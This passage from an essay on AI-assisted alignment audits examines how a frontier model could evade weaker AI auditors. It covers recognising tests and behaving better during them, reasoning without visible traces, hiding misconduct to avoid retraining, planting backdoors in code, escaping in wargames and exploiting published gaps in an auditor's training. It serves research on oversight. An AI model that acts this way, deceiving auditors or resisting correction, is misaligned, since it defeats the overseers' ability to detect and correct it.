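### Tests that the model recognises

An AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Taylor and colleagues warn that this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits.

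A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly affect an audit. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of some kind, but recognises 90% of the auditor's tests and behaves well in those, so that it misbehaves in only 1% of tests. The auditor has a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad act in 100 tests, but will conclude that the problem is about ten times rarer than it is.

An auditor can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers, while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, used a tool that turns activations into text and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. These cases don't show how often this happens. An auditor would also have to test separately whether the belief changed the model's behavior.

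Models are also getting better at thinking without writing their thoughts down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor that reads only what a model writes may therefore find fewer signs that the model recognised a test, even if the model recognises more tests.

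Developers can make tests more realistic, as Anthropic did in Petri 2.0, a new version of its automated auditing tool. Auditors can also examine ordinary use. An AI auditor's ability to read everything is most valuable there, since it does not have to create an artificial situation that might lead the model to misbehave. But ordinary use may rarely include the situations that matter most, such as ones where a model could sabotage its successor, and waiting for the first real case could be dangerous.

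Factory managers also behave better when they know an inspector is coming. Surprise visits work on them because they can't tell which day to prepare for. But a frontier model that can detect an audit when it begins can change its behaviour then, without advance warning.

### Fines, careers and whistleblowers

Human oversight relies heavily on what happens after someone finds a problem. Volkswagen admitted its deception only after regulators threatened to stop it from selling new models. Engineers who lie to investigators may lose their careers or go to prison. Such penalties can deter some people even when overseers catch few violations.

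Developers can retrain, restrict or shut down a misbehaving model, but it is unclear whether this would deter it. That depends on the model's goals, which are part of what the audit is meant to uncover. If those goals include avoiding retraining, the model also has an incentive to hide its misconduct more carefully. Fines can still influence the company that built the model, and may lead it to pay for better audits, but the model's behaviour is separate from the company's.

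An AI auditor also earns no fee from the company and has no career to protect, so it lacks the motives that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. Strange Loop Canon argues that this does not make it independent, because independence is a property of the whole system around the auditor. Someone still decides which evidence the auditor sees, what counts as a pass, and whether the audited model gets the last word. If that person works for a company eager to release the model, the pressure affects the auditor's instructions instead of the auditor itself.

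A frontier model has no colleagues to send in tips, so the closest equivalent may be a model that reports its own misconduct. *AuditBench* found that some models did this when asked. Before they were trained not to confess, models that had learned their hidden behaviour from example conversations admitted it about 9% of the time, and those that had learned it from documents describing the behaviour admitted it about 51% of the time. The more effective method of training them not to confess cut these rates to about 1% and 2%.

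Some models can therefore be made to confess easily, but training can just as easily remove the tendency. Developers might do this by accident if they reward a model for appearing harmless. Taylor and colleagues report that many experts thought training models to be honest about themselves could, with enough effort, become a central part of oversight. But most of this work is at an early stage, and a model trained to confess may not do so outside training.

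### Measuring the size of the gap

The results so far do not show how well a weaker AI audits a stronger one. The agent in *AuditBench* used software that Anthropic makes for its Claude models, and most of its targets were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so the auditor was probably more capable than most of the models it audited. Its success rate of 37% to just over 50% may be higher than a restricted assistant would achieve.

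Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap directly with Elo ratings, like those Khan and colleagues gave their debaters. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or correctly judge an adversary, and gave each model one rating for each role. The usual Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning, so an overseer 400 points behind its adversary in a game should win 9% of the time.

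A gap in general ability matters more in some games than in others. Engels and colleagues expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily, then level off once it plays as well as the game allows. In noughts and crosses, for example, a genius has no advantage over a careful child. A weak overseer can do well at tasks where extra ability stops helping the adversary, but is unlikely to succeed if it falls below the minimum ability the task requires.

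The researchers used their results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the adversary's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a harmful feature that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
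| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Success seems much higher in debate than in the other three games, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time, so the overseer is nearly useless in debate too. In all four games, success generally falls further as the gap grows.

The reason for the fall differs between games. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no more persuasive, presumably because each faced an equally strong opponent. In the code game, adversaries gained more from extra ability than overseers did, because stronger adversaries more often wrote a harmful feature that worked. The overseer was about as likely to notice a working harmful feature from a stronger model as from a weaker one.

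The estimates are also extrapolations. The 10% figure seems to come from extending the fitted trends to stronger models. In the code games the researchers ran, even the strongest adversaries did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The hidden features were often obvious to people, and the models misbehaved because the researchers told them to. A model with its own reasons to deceive might try harder, or at least use different methods.

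### Bridging the gap in steps

The estimates already assume that developers use intermediate overseers when doing so helps. The weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps does not always help.

For example, suppose the final adversary is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in a particular game, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. Direct oversight would succeed about 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps would succeed 43% of the time, so both would succeed 18% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all of them succeed would fall to about 14%.

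Using a series of intermediate overseers helps much more in games that favour the overseer. But each overseer has to be more capable than the last, and the final one would be nearly as capable as the frontier model. Developers would then lose most of the safety that came from keeping the auditor weak.

### A weakness that developers choose

A general rating also describes a restricted assistant poorly. A junior inspector is usually worse than a senior one at most parts of the job. A restricted assistant, by contrast, might reason as well as a strong model and write excellent code but know almost nothing about one subject that its developers removed from its training data. Its average score would be high, but it could miss nearly all misconduct involving that subject.

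Suppose developers filter everything about making dangerous pathogens out of an AI assistant's training data, then have the assistant audit a frontier model that is helping a biologist. In one conversation, the model suggests an unusual change to an experiment. An expert would see that the change makes a virus more dangerous, but the assistant can't tell it apart from the other technical steps. It passes the conversation as safe, even though it has the whole transcript and can follow the grammar of every sentence.

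Alignment work has the same difficulty. If developers remove advanced knowledge of how to train AI models from the assistant, it may not detect that a small change to training code would pass a hidden goal to the next model.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured how much auditing ability a model loses from a given amount of filtering. Chen and colleagues and later work on token filtering measured what models could still do after filtering. The research on auditing agents used auditors whose relevant knowledge had not been deliberately removed.

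A fairly simple experiment would be to train two models in the same way, except that one never sees text about a dangerous subject. Both would then audit the same transcripts, some containing dangerous acts that depend on that subject and some containing other kinds of misconduct. If the filtered model does worse only on the first kind, the difference measures how much the restriction hurts detection. The transcripts should also include harmless technical conversations, since a model that knows nothing about biology might get a high detection rate by flagging every conversation about it.

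Removing dangerous knowledge from the assistant may weaken its auditing only slightly, because recognising a dangerous act often takes less knowledge than carrying it out. A customs officer with a list of banned chemicals can stop a shipment without knowing how to make a weapon from it. Developers could give the assistant similar lists, or rules about which requests to pass on to a human specialist. This would work best for acts that someone has already thought of, and less well when each step is harmless and only the combination is dangerous. A list detailed enough to cover such combinations might put the dangerous knowledge back.

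The assistant could also flag whatever it doesn't understand, but it would first have to recognize that it doesn't understand it, which is hard when a dangerous step looks ordinary. It would also send a lot of legitimate specialist work to people, who would need the expertise the assistant lacks. The number of flags would depend on how often the frontier model works on the restricted subject. The method might therefore be practical for pathogens but not for AI research, which would probably make up much of what the assistant has to read.

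Human inspectors have knowledge gaps too, but the gaps differ between inspectors, and a company can't easily discover them. Every copy of a restricted assistant would have the same gap, so running more copies would not help. The gap may also be public, because developers often publish descriptions of what they removed from a model's training data. A frontier model with access to such a description could identify the subjects its auditor is least able to judge.
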